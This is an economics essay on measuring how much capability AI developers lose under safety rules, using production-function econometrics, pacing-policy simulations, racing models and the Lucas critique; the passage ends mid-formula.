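A firm knows more about its own productivity than an outsider does, and it chooses its inputs accordingly. Economists call this problem simultaneity and have known about it since Marschak and Andrews described it in 1944. Ackerberg, Caves and Frazer (2015), in *Identification Properties of Recent Production Function Estimators*, consider it perhaps the main statistical difficulty in estimating production functions. A developer that has just found a better training method will probably order more chips, and it may also feel able to fund more safety research. A developer that is falling behind may cut safety research to catch up.

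The comparison would be sound if developers set their safety shares without regard to productivity, for example by lottery. Cunningham and colleagues propose an experiment in which a developer gives its teams random amounts of labour and compute. The experiment could also assign random amounts of safety work, but only a developer could run it, and it would measure the effect on a team rather than a whole company.

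Without a lottery, an economist can follow the same developer over time, so any permanent advantage cancels out. If A raises its safety share from 10 to 15 and its gain falls from 18 to 17, the loss is 0.2 per point of safety share. This works only if A's productivity stays at 20. If it rises to 22 in the same year, the gain becomes 19, and safety again appears to help. Ackerberg and colleagues report that this approach has worked poorly in practice and often produces implausibly low estimates of what capital contributes. It looks even less promising for AI, where research methods change every year.

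Whitfill and Wu avoided part of the problem by studying the ratio of compute to labour, which doesn't change when productivity makes both inputs equally more useful. But their method assumes that a developer can adjust both inputs freely, and Ackerberg and colleagues warn that this assumption can fail for capital, which is slow and costly to adjust. Developers often commit to chips and data centres well in advance. The equation also leaves out safety work.

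### Finding an instrument

An instrument is something that affects capability only by changing the safety share. Suppose a state passes a law that makes the developers based there raise their safety shares by 5 points. If their yearly capability gains then fall by 1 unit relative to developers elsewhere, the loss is 0.2 units per point. The economist doesn't need to know anyone's productivity, provided it would have changed by the same amount in both groups without the law.

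The assumption of "no other effect" is hard to satisfy. The law might also deter investors or persuade researchers to move, and the economist would then wrongly attribute those losses to safety work. A widely reported AI accident might push developers to do more safety research, but it might also drive away customers. And if a law applies to every developer at once, the economist has no unaffected developers to compare them with.

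Input prices are the traditional instrument for estimating production functions. When compute becomes more expensive for one firm and not another, the first firm buys less of it for reasons unrelated to its productivity. Ackerberg and colleagues point out that this works only if the price differences don't reflect input quality or volume discounts. In AI, a developer may pay less for chips because it signed a very large contract, which it could do because investors expected its research to succeed. Even a perfect price instrument would change all of a developer's compute, including what it uses for safety. It could help an economist estimate how much compute contributes to capability, but not how much capability is lost when the share of compute used for safety rises by one percentage point.

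Doraszelski and Li (2025), in *A Generalized Control Function Approach to Production Function Estimation*, note that economists widely regard direct instruments for production functions as difficult or even impossible to find. They suggest using only the unexpected part of a price change, after controlling for the prices a firm paid before. A fire at one chip supplier, for example, might cause an unexpected price change. Each added control makes the estimate more trustworthy but less precise, because it leaves less variation to learn from.

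### Inferring productivity from chip orders

Olley and Pakes (1996) took a different approach, using a firm's decisions to infer its productivity. In the simplest version,

y = β₀ + βₖk + βₗl + ω + ε,

where y, k and l are the logarithms of output, capital and labour. The firm knows its productivity ω when it chooses its inputs, while ε is a surprise or an error in the records. Olley and Pakes assumed that investment i depends only on k and ω, and that a more productive firm with the same capital always invests more. Two firms with the same capital and investment must then have the same productivity, so ω can be written as a function h(k, i).

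The economist first regresses output on labour and a flexible function of k and i, which gives βₗ and removes ε. The economist then splits productivity into a part that last year's productivity predicts and a part that is new. The firm ordered this year's capital before it knew the new part, so capital and the new part should be unrelated, and the economist chooses the βₖ that makes them unrelated.

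Levinsohn and Petrin (2000), in *Estimating Production Functions Using Inputs to Control for Unobservables*, later replaced investment with intermediate inputs, such as materials. Ackerberg and colleagues found that the first step can't estimate βₗ if a firm also chooses its labour based only on k and ω, because labour then can't vary once k and i are fixed. They estimated βₗ in the second step instead.

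For AI, chip orders could stand in for productivity. If two developers have the same number of chips, the one that orders more presumably expects more from its research. The economist could then compare developers with equal chips and equal orders but different safety shares. But if managers choose the safety share based only on chips and productivity, these developers will all have the same share, which is the problem that Ackerberg and colleagues found with labour. If the shares differ because some managers care more about safety, those managers may also order fewer chips at the same level of productivity, and the economist can no longer infer productivity from chip orders.

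Orders also depend on access to money and on what rivals do. Doraszelski and Li (2025), in *Production Function Estimation without Invertibility*, show that hidden differences in financing, demand or competition can each bias the method. They also devised a test of whether a firm's current decisions fully reveal its productivity. If they do, its earlier decisions shouldn't improve a prediction of its output. In data on Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2006 and American industries from 1958 to 2018, they clearly did. Their corrections reduce the bias, and in some cases remove it.

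Another option is to use rivals' productivity shocks as instruments, as Ackerberg and De Loecker (2024) propose in *Production Function Identification Under Imperfect Competition*. When a rival's productivity falls, a firm gains customers and buys more inputs, even though its own productivity hasn't changed. The assumption that the firm's own productivity stays the same is harder to defend in AI, because developers learn from one another. A rival's discovery may take customers from a developer and also improve that developer's models.

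The small number of developers is a more basic obstacle. The statistical theory behind these methods assumes that the number of firms grows without limit while the number of years stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu had four firms. Even a simple version of h(k, i), with squares and a cross-product, has six coefficients, and the method lets them change every year. With four developers, that function alone could fit each year's outputs exactly, whatever the effect of safety. With ten developers, the economist would have four more observations each year than coefficients in that function.

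### The shape of the loss

Suppose an economist did find a good instrument and used it to show that raising the safety share from 5 to 10 percent lowers capability by 1 unit a year. The 25 percent rule would raise the share from 5 to 25 percent, so the economist would have to extrapolate beyond the data.

| Assumed shape of the loss | Loss from 5 to 10 percent | Loss from 5 to 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
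| Proportional to the logarithm of the share | 1 | 2.3 |
| Proportional to the share | 1 | 4 |
| Proportional to the square of the share | 1 | 8 |

All three shapes fit the evidence exactly. The logarithm would be right if the first safety projects disrupted the company most, and the square would be right if developers gave up their least useful experiments first. To choose among the three, an economist would need reliable comparisons at several shares, including some near 25 percent. Whitfill and Wu's production function also assumes a shape, because it holds the elasticity constant, and this adds to the uncertainty from the disagreement between their two estimates.

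### Measuring safety work and hidden models

Estimating the equation also requires an accurate safety share for each developer. Whitfill and Wu's data include no measure of safety work, so an economist would have to add one. Random errors in that measure would make the capability loss from safety work look smaller than it is. If half the variation in recorded shares is error, a regression will on average estimate a loss of 0.1 a point instead of 0.2. *Production Function Estimation and Capital Measurement Error* (Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2016) deals with a similar problem by using past investment as an instrument for badly measured capital. A second, independent measure of safety work, such as the number of people doing it, might work as an instrument here.

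That wouldn't correct errors that developers make on purpose. Suppose a developer moves 5 points of compute into safety, loses 1 unit of capability, and also relabels 10 points of ordinary reliability testing as safety. Its recorded safety share rises by 15 points, so the loss appears to be 0.07 units per point instead of 0.2. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) acknowledge that safety work is hard to separate from capability work, because much work makes a model both safer and more capable. They propose that developers file auditable, itemised reports justifying each activity they count as only reducing risk. Such reports would give economists much of what they need, though some activities would still be hard to classify.

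Capability is hard to measure too, because outsiders can test only the models that developers let them use. Suppose developer B, which does more safety work, also holds back its best model for further checks, so the public sees a gain of 16 instead of 20. A comparison with A now suggests that each point of safety lowers capability by 0.1. This estimate has the right sign only because one error partly cancels another. Developers could solve this by giving an auditor dated test scores for all their models.

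Revenue can't substitute for the capability of a secret model, even though it is easier to observe. *On the Non-Identification of Revenue Production Functions* (2022) shows that economists who use revenue instead of output can identify neither the production function nor productivity. Revenue depends on price as well as output, so a developer whose main rival leaves the market can earn more without improving its models.

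### Two possible responses from rivals

The industry cost also depends on how rivals respond, and a model may allow several responses. Suppose developers A and B are each deciding whether to start a training run. A run earns $100 million if the other developer stays out and $30 million if both go ahead, so both go ahead. A safety rule then adds $40 million to the cost of each run. A single run now earns $60 million, but two would lose $10 million each, so only one developer will train. The model doesn't determine which one. If A's run would advance the best AI by 18 units and B's by 20, the industry cost is 2 units if A trains and zero if B does.

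Economists call a model like this incomplete, because it predicts a set of outcomes instead of one. They can complete it by assuming, for example, that the richer developer always moves first. Checking such an assumption would require data on many similar contests. Studies of market entry often have data on many separate local markets, but the frontier of AI is closer to a single market with five to ten developers.

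Economists can also leave the model incomplete and work out every outcome it allows. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) shows how to do this once they have identified the model's parameters by another method. *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions* (2026) treats the counterfactual as one more unknown in the model and estimates the range of values it can take.

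### Training runs just below a legal threshold

Laws that start to apply at a certain size are another source of evidence. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen studied France, where many labour regulations begin at 50 workers. Unusually many firms stop just short of 50, and the more growth they give up to stay there, the more the regulations must cost them.

AI rules have thresholds too. According to Casper and colleagues, an American export framework from 2025 covered models developed with more than 10²⁶ operations. Suppose that a run at such a threshold costs $100 million, that compute costs the same per unit at any size, and that the law imposes a fixed cost F on every run above the threshold. A developer whose ideal run is slightly above the threshold will shrink it, and one whose ideal run is much larger will comply. If there are no runs between the threshold and 1.3 times that size, then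 a developer whose ideal run is at the top of that gap would do equally well by shrinking or complying, and F equals the profit it would lose by shrinking.

To calculate that profit, the economist again has to assume a shape. If a run's value rises with the logarithm of its compute, shrinking from 1.3 to 1 sacrifices $34.1 million of value and saves $30 million of compute:

F = 130 × ln(1.3) − 30 = $4.1 million.

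If value rises with the square root of compute, F is only $2.0 million. Either way, the developer gives up 23 percent of its compute to avoid a fairly small cost.

France has many firms with about 50 workers, so a gap in their sizes is easy to see. Suppose there were only 20 training runs, spread at random over a tenfold range of compute on a logarithmic scale. About two should fall between 1 and 1.3 times the threshold, but there would be a 9 percent chance that none did. Finding no runs in that range would therefore be weak evidence that the law had any effect.

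The way developers count compute creates a bigger problem. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model reported to have cost less than $6 million to develop. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model that helped to train it. They also criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for recommending that developers leave out repeated computations and abandoned versions. Under such rules, a developer could use 1.2 times the threshold amount of compute and report using 0.95 times. An economist who saw a cluster of runs below the threshold would wrongly infer that developers had reduced their compute, rather than left some of it out of their reports.

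Casper and colleagues would count nearly everything a developer spends on a model, except work that only reduces risk. If that work counted, a developer just below the threshold could make room for more training by cutting safety tests, and the threshold itself would change the safety effort that the economist wants to study. They also recommend separate thresholds for compute and money. A developer can stay under a compute limit by paying people to write training data instead of generating it with AI, so a smaller compute figure needn't mean a less capable model.

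Comparing models just above and just below a law's threshold would be fair if chance decided which side each model fell on. But when developers shrink their training runs to avoid the law, the models just below the threshold include those whose developers were most eager to avoid it. The comparison also reveals little about developers whose runs are far above the threshold, where a rule for frontier developers matters most.

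### Questions that need less of the model

Marschak's point that some questions can be answered without a full model also holds for decisions that people or firms make repeatedly, such as whether to stay in a market. *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models* (Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues, 2021) shows which questions about such decisions can be answered this way.

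In the paper's example, a firm pays an entry cost to join a market and a fixed cost each year, and receives a scrap value when it leaves. Data on entry and exit can't separate the three amounts, so researchers usually set one of them to zero. The table shows the chance that a firm enters when demand is medium, after researchers make this assumption.

| | True model | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
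|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Chance of entry now | 87.5% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| With a subsidy of 0.9 | 90.3% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| With a 10 percent cut in entry cost | 90.3% | 87.3% | 99.8% |

All three versions fit the firm's past behaviour, and they predict the same effect for the flat subsidy because it adds a known amount to the payoff from entering. Their predictions differ for the percentage cut because its size depends on the estimated entry cost, which is different in each version. With the scrap value set to zero, the estimated entry cost is negative, so a 10 percent cut moves it closer to zero and makes entry less attractive.

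Kalouptsidi and colleagues found the same pattern in data on American farmland. They estimated one model that set certain costs of taking land out of crops to zero, and another that used land prices to avoid this assumption. Both gave 0.57 for the long-run response of cropland to crop returns. But for a policy resembling a fertiliser tax, the first model predicted 32 percent more cropland and the second 16 percent less. They also rejected the assumption of zero costs, based on the land prices.

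Some AI safety rules are therefore easier to analyse than others. A flat fee of $50 million for testing each frontier model resembles the flat subsidy, because the economist knows the amount. The cost of the 25 percent rule depends on what the diverted compute would have earned and on what safety research is worth to the developer, and the economist can't read either from the rule. A ban on one option, such as releasing a model's weights to the public, can also be easier to analyse, since Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that data can identify how people behave once an option disappears. But data generally can't identify what would happen if every developer could comply as cheaply as the best one.

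These results assume that the economist knows how much decision-makers value the future and how the random part of their choices is distributed. They also cover a single decision-maker, not rivals who respond to each other. Predicting what developers will do isn't always enough to calculate what they will lose.

### Reporting a range

When the assumptions don't determine a single number, an economist can report every number consistent with them, an approach called partial identification. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals*, by Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues, does this for models of repeated choices, where the possible values of a single quantity form an interval.

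Christensen and Connault (2021), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, start from a standard model of choice, such as the logit model of AI users, and gradually relax its assumption about the distribution of the random terms. They consider all distributions within a distance δ of the standard one that still fit the data, and calculate the smallest and largest answers that result.

Christensen and Connault tried this on a study of marriage in the United States. Using the standard distribution, the study had found that the marriage-market gain from finishing college, compared with having only some college education, rose from negative to positive for white women born between 1941 and 1968. At δ = 0.01, the distributions they plotted looked almost identical to the standard one, yet the range of answers included both negative and positive values for every year of birth, so the change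 of sign was no longer certain. The range shrank by about 67 percent when they required a kind of symmetry in people's random preferences for different types of spouse. With that assumption, the evidence again showed an increase over time, so the finding depends on the symmetry.

The same approach works for developers A and B. To match the data, B's productivity lead must be 2 + 20c, so any limit on the lead also limits the loss c.

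| Assumption added | Possible loss per point of safety share |
|---|---|
| None | Any value |
| B is at least as productive as A | −0.1 or more |
| B's lead is no more than 8 | −0.1 to 0.3 |
| Safety work never raises capability | 0 to 0.3 |

If the loss is proportional to the share, raising the share from 5 to 25 percent means losing between zero and 6 units of capability a year. The true figure in the example is 4. A legislator who would accept a loss of 6 can vote for the rule without knowing more, but one who would accept only 3 needs a reason to believe that B's lead is at most 5.

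## Simulating a safety rule

Economists and forecasters have simulated recent proposals to "pace" AI, which means delaying the arrival of AI above some level of ability. As in any structural study, they solve a model with and without the rule, but they mostly assume its parameter values instead of estimating them.

### Four ways to slow a developer

The 25 percent rule comes from one of these proposals, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), which lists four options for the American government.

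| Option | Example |
|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Developers use all their compute to serve outside customers |
| Compute floors | At least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research |
| Lag on research models | Developers do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier |
| Risk ceiling | Each company may cause less than 1 percent existential risk a month, as judged by outside assessors |

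The two floors leave 5 percent of compute for making AI more capable. To simulate them, the AI Futures Project used its own forecasting model and assumed that the floors take effect when AI can fully automate software engineering, a milestone it calls the Automated Coder. It also assumed that the published safety work would advance capability as much as another 5 percent of compute. The simulated developer therefore has the equivalent of 10 percent of its compute for capability research.

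The proposal charts the simulated paths and describes their shape, but doesn't state any delay in months. Compared with the floors, the nine-month lag allows faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high ones. Most of the extra time from the floors comes early, but the AI Futures Project would rather have it late, when it expects AI to be both more dangerous and more useful for safety research.

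In a later proposal on the group's blog, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on compute for capability research, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

### The four parts of Gan's model

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the same proposals in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The model is simple enough to solve partly by hand. It covers the "takeoff period", which starts at the Automated Coder and ends with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its four parts are compute and capability research, safety knowledge, danger, and customer services.

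Compute, K, doubles every six months whatever the rule. The developer gives a share x of it to capability research, s to safety research and i to customers. Without a rule, these shares are 50, 5 and 45 percent. Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end, at the speed

dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε.

φ(F) measures how much a model of capability F helps with research, and it rises tenfold over the period. Gan sets ε to one half, so a developer needs four times the research compute to progress twice as fast.

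Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, at the rate

dS/dt = σ × (0.5 + 0.5√(s/0.05)).

At the usual 5 percent share, a month of safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. A share of 25 percent speeds up learning only 1.6 times, so a month removes about 13 percent. The danger at any moment is

[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S),

where h(F) is the danger of having a model of that capability in use and k(F) is the danger of each further advance. Slower progress gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also means more months with each dangerous model.

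Customers receive services worth √(Q(F) × iK) a month, where Q(F), the quality of the models, rises tenfold over the period. When the developer slows down for safety, customers may get less compute now and may wait longer for better models.

### From a share of compute to an arrival date

Gan can calculate how long the takeoff period lasts for any constant research share. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, first divides the capability equation by φ(F) and adds up both sides over the whole period. The left side is then the total research needed to get from 0 to 1, which is the same at every speed. The right side is the research that the developer has done by the time T when it arrives. Apart from a constant, this is

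x^ε × (e^(γT) − 1),

where γ is ε times the growth rate of compute. If the developer arrives after T₀ months with its usual share x₀, both shares must produce the same total, so

e^(γT(x)) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1).

Gan takes T₀ to be 18 months. With compute doubling every six months and ε at one half, e^(γt) doubles every twelve, so e^(γT₀) is 2^1.5, or 2.83. Halving the research share from 50 to 25 percent gives

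1 + √2 × 1.83 = 3.59,

and 2 has to be raised to the power 1.84 to reach 3.59. The developer arrives after 1.84 × 12 = 22.1 months. Half the research compute therefore means a delay of about four months.

The delay stays this short because a slower developer does more of its research later, when it has far more compute. The next table shows how the delay depends on Gan's assumptions. Every row keeps the 18 months for a developer with its usual share.

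| Assumption | Months with 25 percent for research | Months with 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Gan's values | 22.1 | 33.1 |
| Research speed responds less to compute (ε = 0.25) | 20.6 | 27.5 |
| Research speed is proportional to compute (ε = 1) | 23.4 | 36.9 |
| Compute doubles once a year | 23.4 | 39.8 |
| Compute does not grow | 25.5 | 56.9 |

For a cut to 5 percent, compute growth matters more than ε. AI's contribution to research, φ(F), doesn't appear in the formula because the 18-month figure already includes it.

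The formula also estimates how much capability the developer loses under the 25 percent rule. The developer has to raise its safety share by 20 percentage points, and the loss depends on which other uses it cuts to do so.

| Who gives up the 20 points | Research share | Arrival | Immediate loss of customer services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 50% | 18.0 months | 25% |
| Both, in proportion | 39.5% | 19.4 months | 11% |
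| Capability research | 30% | 21.0 months | None |

Under the 25 percent rule alone, the developer can choose a delay of anywhere from zero to three months. Adding the 70 percent floor for customers removes that choice. If published safety work helps capability as much as the AI Futures Project assumes, the developer then has the equivalent of a 10 percent research share and arrives after about 28 months, ten months late.

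For a 15 percent cap, the formula gives a delay of about seven months, while Larsen and Dean estimate a year. The two figures measure different things because Larsen and Dean's cap starts in January 2027, perhaps well before the Automated Coder, and their example company uses 64 percent of its compute for capability research rather than 50 percent.

### What customers lose

Taking the compute from customers rather than from research protects the arrival date, but customers don't always lose less that way. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares the two sources by how much danger each removes for a given loss of services. Which source is better for customers depends mostly on what happens to research compute when the takeoff period ends. If all of it can serve customers immediately, they gain a lot from an early finish and lose less by giving up compute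 now. If less than 63.5 percent of all compute can serve them afterwards, they lose less from a cut in research.

That answer depends on how the developer initially divides its compute. Gan usually assumes that the developer uses half its compute for capability research, but the answer reverses if that share exceeds about 64 percent. In one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, at least 73 percent of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, drawing on capability research sacrifices less, even if customers could use everything it frees.

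A government could also promise both that danger will stay below a ceiling and that no level of capability will arrive more than a year late. In Gan's example, a developer can keep both promises by spending all its compute on safety for 12 months and then following the path it would otherwise have taken. Compute has quadrupled by then, so following that path takes an eighth of it instead of half. The other seven eighths also go to safety research, and customers get nothing until the takeoff period ends at month 30.

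This deprives customers of 13 percent of the value of their services over five years, and all of it over two. The five-year figure is so much lower because compute and quality grow quickly, which makes five years of normal service worth almost 14 times as much as two. It also depends on the assumption that service returns to normal as soon as the takeoff ends. A legislator who saw only the 13 percent might not realise that it included two and a half years without any service.

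Both figures assume that the government must allow for safety research productivity as low as 69 percent of Gan's main value. If the government could rule out anything below the main value, the smallest loss under a plan of this kind would be 4.1 percent over five years. If productivity might be lower than 57 percent of the main value, no plan could guarantee that both promises would be kept.

A risk ceiling alone has no fixed capability cost, because the developer slows down as much as it must to stay under it. Gan chose a ceiling and a set of compute floors that each cause a year's delay at the main value.

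| Productivity of safety research | Longest delay under the floors | Longest delay under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Main value | 12 months | 12 months |
| Half | 12 months | 25 months |
| A quarter | 12 months | 52 months |

The floors make the delay predictable, but they don't make the danger predictable. If safety research achieved nothing, the floors would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous model.

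### Three developers in a race

So far the developer has followed the rule. In Gan's racing model, three developers instead each choose a research share. A developer that arrives early is more likely to win commercial leadership, and a one-year head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe caused by any of them would destroy all three businesses, but each developer's research accounts for only a third of the danger.

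A developer accepts one more month of delay only if the month reduces total danger by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, which measures their impatience, κ is the strength of the contest, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With Gan's numbers, impatience and the shared danger account for 0.75 percent and the contest for 7.5 percent, for a total of about 8.3 percent. Under a rule that sets the same research share for every developer, none can gain on another, and a month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces danger by just 0.25 percent.

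The racing developers put 50 percent of their compute into research and arrive after 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule that maximises their joint payoff, they put 0.06 percent into research and arrive after 69 months, with a 6 percent probability of catastrophe.

The 51 extra months aren't a forecast for any rule a government is considering. Gan's common rule leaves out what customers lose and the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else. A research share of 0.06 percent is less than an 800th of the usual one, and nobody has evidence that the square-root relation between compute and research speed holds over such a range. If compute didn't grow, the same share would lengthen the takeoff period to more than 40 years. When Gan limits the delay to 12 months, the best common share is 7.7 percent.

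A rule that binds only one company has a very different effect. If one developer cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent. According to the arrival formula, those two finish after about 20 months. The restrained company is more than four years late, but the industry's best AI is only two months late.

### When a rule speeds developers up

In the racing model, the 25 percent rule makes capability arrive in 15.8 months instead of 18, so its capability cost is negative. Gan requires all three developers to spend 25 percent of their compute on safety research and lets them choose how to divide the rest. Because more safety research makes speed less dangerous, the developers raise the share they spend on capability research from 50 to 75 percent, leaving nothing for customers. The probability of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent.

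The size of this effect isn't credible, because the developers in Gan's model earn nothing from customers during the race and so lose nothing by abandoning them. Real developers need that revenue to pay for chips. But the example shows why the AI Futures Project's two floors belong together, because developers couldn't respond this way if 70 percent of compute were reserved for customers.

Voluntary commitments leave developers the same freedom. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

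A rise in the price of compute can also make AI development either safer or more dangerous. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competing developers that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. When the developers are alike, more expensive compute makes them safer only if performance grows faster with spending than safety does. Otherwise it makes a disaster more likely. The 25 percent rule works partly like a price rise, so an economist would need to know which grows faster to predict whether this effect would increase or reduce safety.

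Other rules backfire because one company relies on another to comply. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (PNAS, July 2026) modelled a builder that makes a general-purpose AI system and a deployer that adapts it for customers. They found that a weak safety standard for the deployer alone can make the final product less safe. For example, suppose that without a standard the builder supplies 6 units of safety and the deployer adds 2. A law then requires the deployer to bring the total to 7. The builder can now cut its contribution to 3 because the deployer has to supply the other 4, and the product ends up with 7 units instead of 8. A standard of 9 would prevent this drop. Laufer and colleagues also found that stronger, well-placed rules can benefit both companies.

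*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a foreign rival that is six months behind the leading country and initially gets 81 percent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. A rule that slows the leader therefore slows the follower too, so the world loses more capability than the leader does alone. But a risk ceiling or a lag on research models slows the leader mainly near the end, when the follower can use its own very capable AI to catch up. In Gan's example, both rules make the leader less likely to cause a catastrophe but raise the probability of one worldwide.

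The result depends on how quickly the follower can advance alone. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States has room to slow down because it has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and that this advantage matters more as AI does more of the research.

### Where the numbers come from

None of Gan's main inputs is an estimate from developers' data.

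| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Takeoff period without a rule | 18 months | Judgment of the AI Futures Project |
| Probability of catastrophe without a rule | 75% | Judgment of the AI Futures Project |
| Probability with a risk ceiling | 40% | Judgment of the AI Futures Project, which Gan applies to a 12-month pause |
| Research share of racing developers | 50% | Imposed by Gan |
| Doubling time of compute | 6 months | Assumed |
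| Response of research speed to compute, ε | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Prize's share of what is at stake, π | 0.5 | Assumed |
| Speed of research | Set by a constant in φ(F) | Fitted to the 18 months |
| Overall level of danger | Set by a constant in h(F) and k(F) | Fitted to the 75% |
| Productivity of safety research, σ | 0.086 a month | Fitted to the 40% |
| Strength of the contest, κ | 0.075 a month | Fitted to the 50% |

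Gan fitted the model by solving for four parameters that reproduce four chosen targets, not by estimating them from observed behaviour. A model with as many free parameters as targets will usually match them exactly, so the match is no evidence that the model is right. The 18 months in the racing result is one of those targets, so only the 69 months is a result of the model.

The target of a 50 percent research share fixes only the product of κ and π, so a strong contest for a small prize fits as well as a weak contest for a large one. Gan therefore had to choose π before the target could determine κ. When Gan halves π and leaves κ unchanged, the racing developers put only 8 percent of their compute into research.

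No value of κ makes a research share of 50 percent every developer's best response to the others if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, or if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. When that probability is 10 percent, a month of delay reduces danger by only 0.63 percent, less than the 0.75 percent that developers require even without a contest. They would therefore put more than half their compute into research whatever the prize. The probability threshold affects many potential users of the model. In surveys that Gan cites, the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent, although those surveys don't ask about a full-speed takeoff.

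Changing the assumptions can alter the answer considerably before the fit fails. Lowering the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 25 percent raises the best common research share from 0.06 to 0.72 percent, and the arrival formula then gives 48 months instead of 69. Gan acknowledges this and writes that the numbers "describe a scenario; they are not estimates".

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) relies more on data. It combines a model of AI progress with OpenAI's compute spending from 2018 to 2025 and the company's forecasts to predict how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI's ability to complete longer tasks. In two families of open models, Llama and Qwen, the logarithm of task length rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, as the theory predicts. This supports the assumed link between training compute and capability, but doesn't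 show how a developer would divide its compute under a safety rule.

Larsen and Dean's proposal could supply some of the missing data. Besides the cap, they want developers to regularly disclose how they divide their compute, and they want an independent auditor to check the figures. Economists could then replace Gan's 50, 5 and 45 percent with the shares developers report. If developers also reported how fast their research progressed as those shares changed, economists could start to estimate ε instead of assuming it.

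## The Lucas critique

Suppose developers did report how they divide their compute, and an economist used five years of those reports to estimate how research speed responds to compute. The estimate could fit all five years and still be wrong under the 25 percent rule, because developers would reorganise their research in response to the rule. Robert Lucas raised this objection in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) to the models governments then used to compare economic policies. Economists now call it the Lucas critique.

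### Why the parameters move

The models had the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, uₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x is government policy, such as tax rates, and u stands for random shocks. Economists estimated the parameters θ from past data. To evaluate a new policy, they changed x, left θ alone and calculated what would happen to y.

Lucas objected that θ contains people's responses to policy. Households decide how much to spend, and firms how much to invest, partly by guessing what the government will do later. If λ describes the government's rule, these decisions depend on λ, so θ should be written as θ(λ). A new rule affects the economy directly through x and indirectly through θ, as people change how they decide. Lucas credited earlier economists, including Marschak, with anticipating the argument.

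A model can have this flaw and still forecast well. Lucas noticed that professional forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and adjusting the constants to match recent errors. If θ drifts slowly, a model updated this way will predict the next quarter accurately, but its long-run predictions about a new policy may be worthless. Similarly, someone who updates an AI trend line every month may have an excellent record of predicting the next model's benchmark scores, but that record is no evidence that the trend would hold under a safety rule.

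### A tax credit that firms expect to end

Lucas's investment example shows how large the error can be. Governments sometimes offer firms a tax credit for buying equipment, and Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated how much extra investment such credits produce. Their method treated every credit as permanent, but a government trying to end a recession usually offers the credit for a short time, so that firms will bring their purchases forward.

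Suppose a firm pays 14 percent interest and buys a $100 machine that loses 15 percent of its value each year. The firm's cost of using the machine for a year is the purchase price plus interest, minus the machine's value at the end of the year. The credit is 10 percent.

| What firms expect | Price plus interest | Value after a year | Cost of a year's use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit, now or later | $114.00 | $85.00 | $29.00 |
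| A permanent credit | $102.60 | $76.50 | $26.10 |
| A credit this year only | $102.60 | $85.00 | $17.60 |

The permanent credit saves the firm $2.90, and the temporary one saves $11.40. The permanent credit saves less because next year's buyers can also get a new machine for $90, which lowers the value of a used one. The used machine keeps its value if the credit is temporary.

Lucas considered a credit that comes and goes. Let p be the chance that a credit now in force continues next year, and q the chance that one not in force returns. With interest rate r and depreciation δ, switching the credit on raises investment by

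[1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)] / (r + δ)

times as much as the standard method predicts. If the credit always lasts one year and then disappears for five on average, p is 0 and q is 1/5, and the true effect is 4.5 times the estimate. Part of this comes from the years without a credit, when firms put off buying in the hope that it will return. If the credit came and went every other year, the true effect would be about 7 times the estimate. Lucas assumed that firms adjust their equipment within a year, and thought that more realistic delays would make the ratio somewhat smaller.

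Expectations would matter in the same way for a trial of the 25 percent rule. The developer in the running example can cut its loss of capability compute from 21 to 12 percent by buying more chips, but it would hesitate to buy chips that last for years if the rule might end after one year. A one-year trial could therefore show a 21 percent loss when a permanent rule would cause a 12 percent loss.

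### Inflation and unemployment in the 1970s

The best-known case is the Phillips curve, the observation that unemployment tends to be low when inflation is high. By the early 1970s, most large forecasting models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation.

In Lucas's model, a seller sees the price of their own product rise and can't tell whether demand for it has grown or all prices are rising. They therefore produce a little more. Output exceeds its normal level by

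β × τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (inflation − expected inflation),

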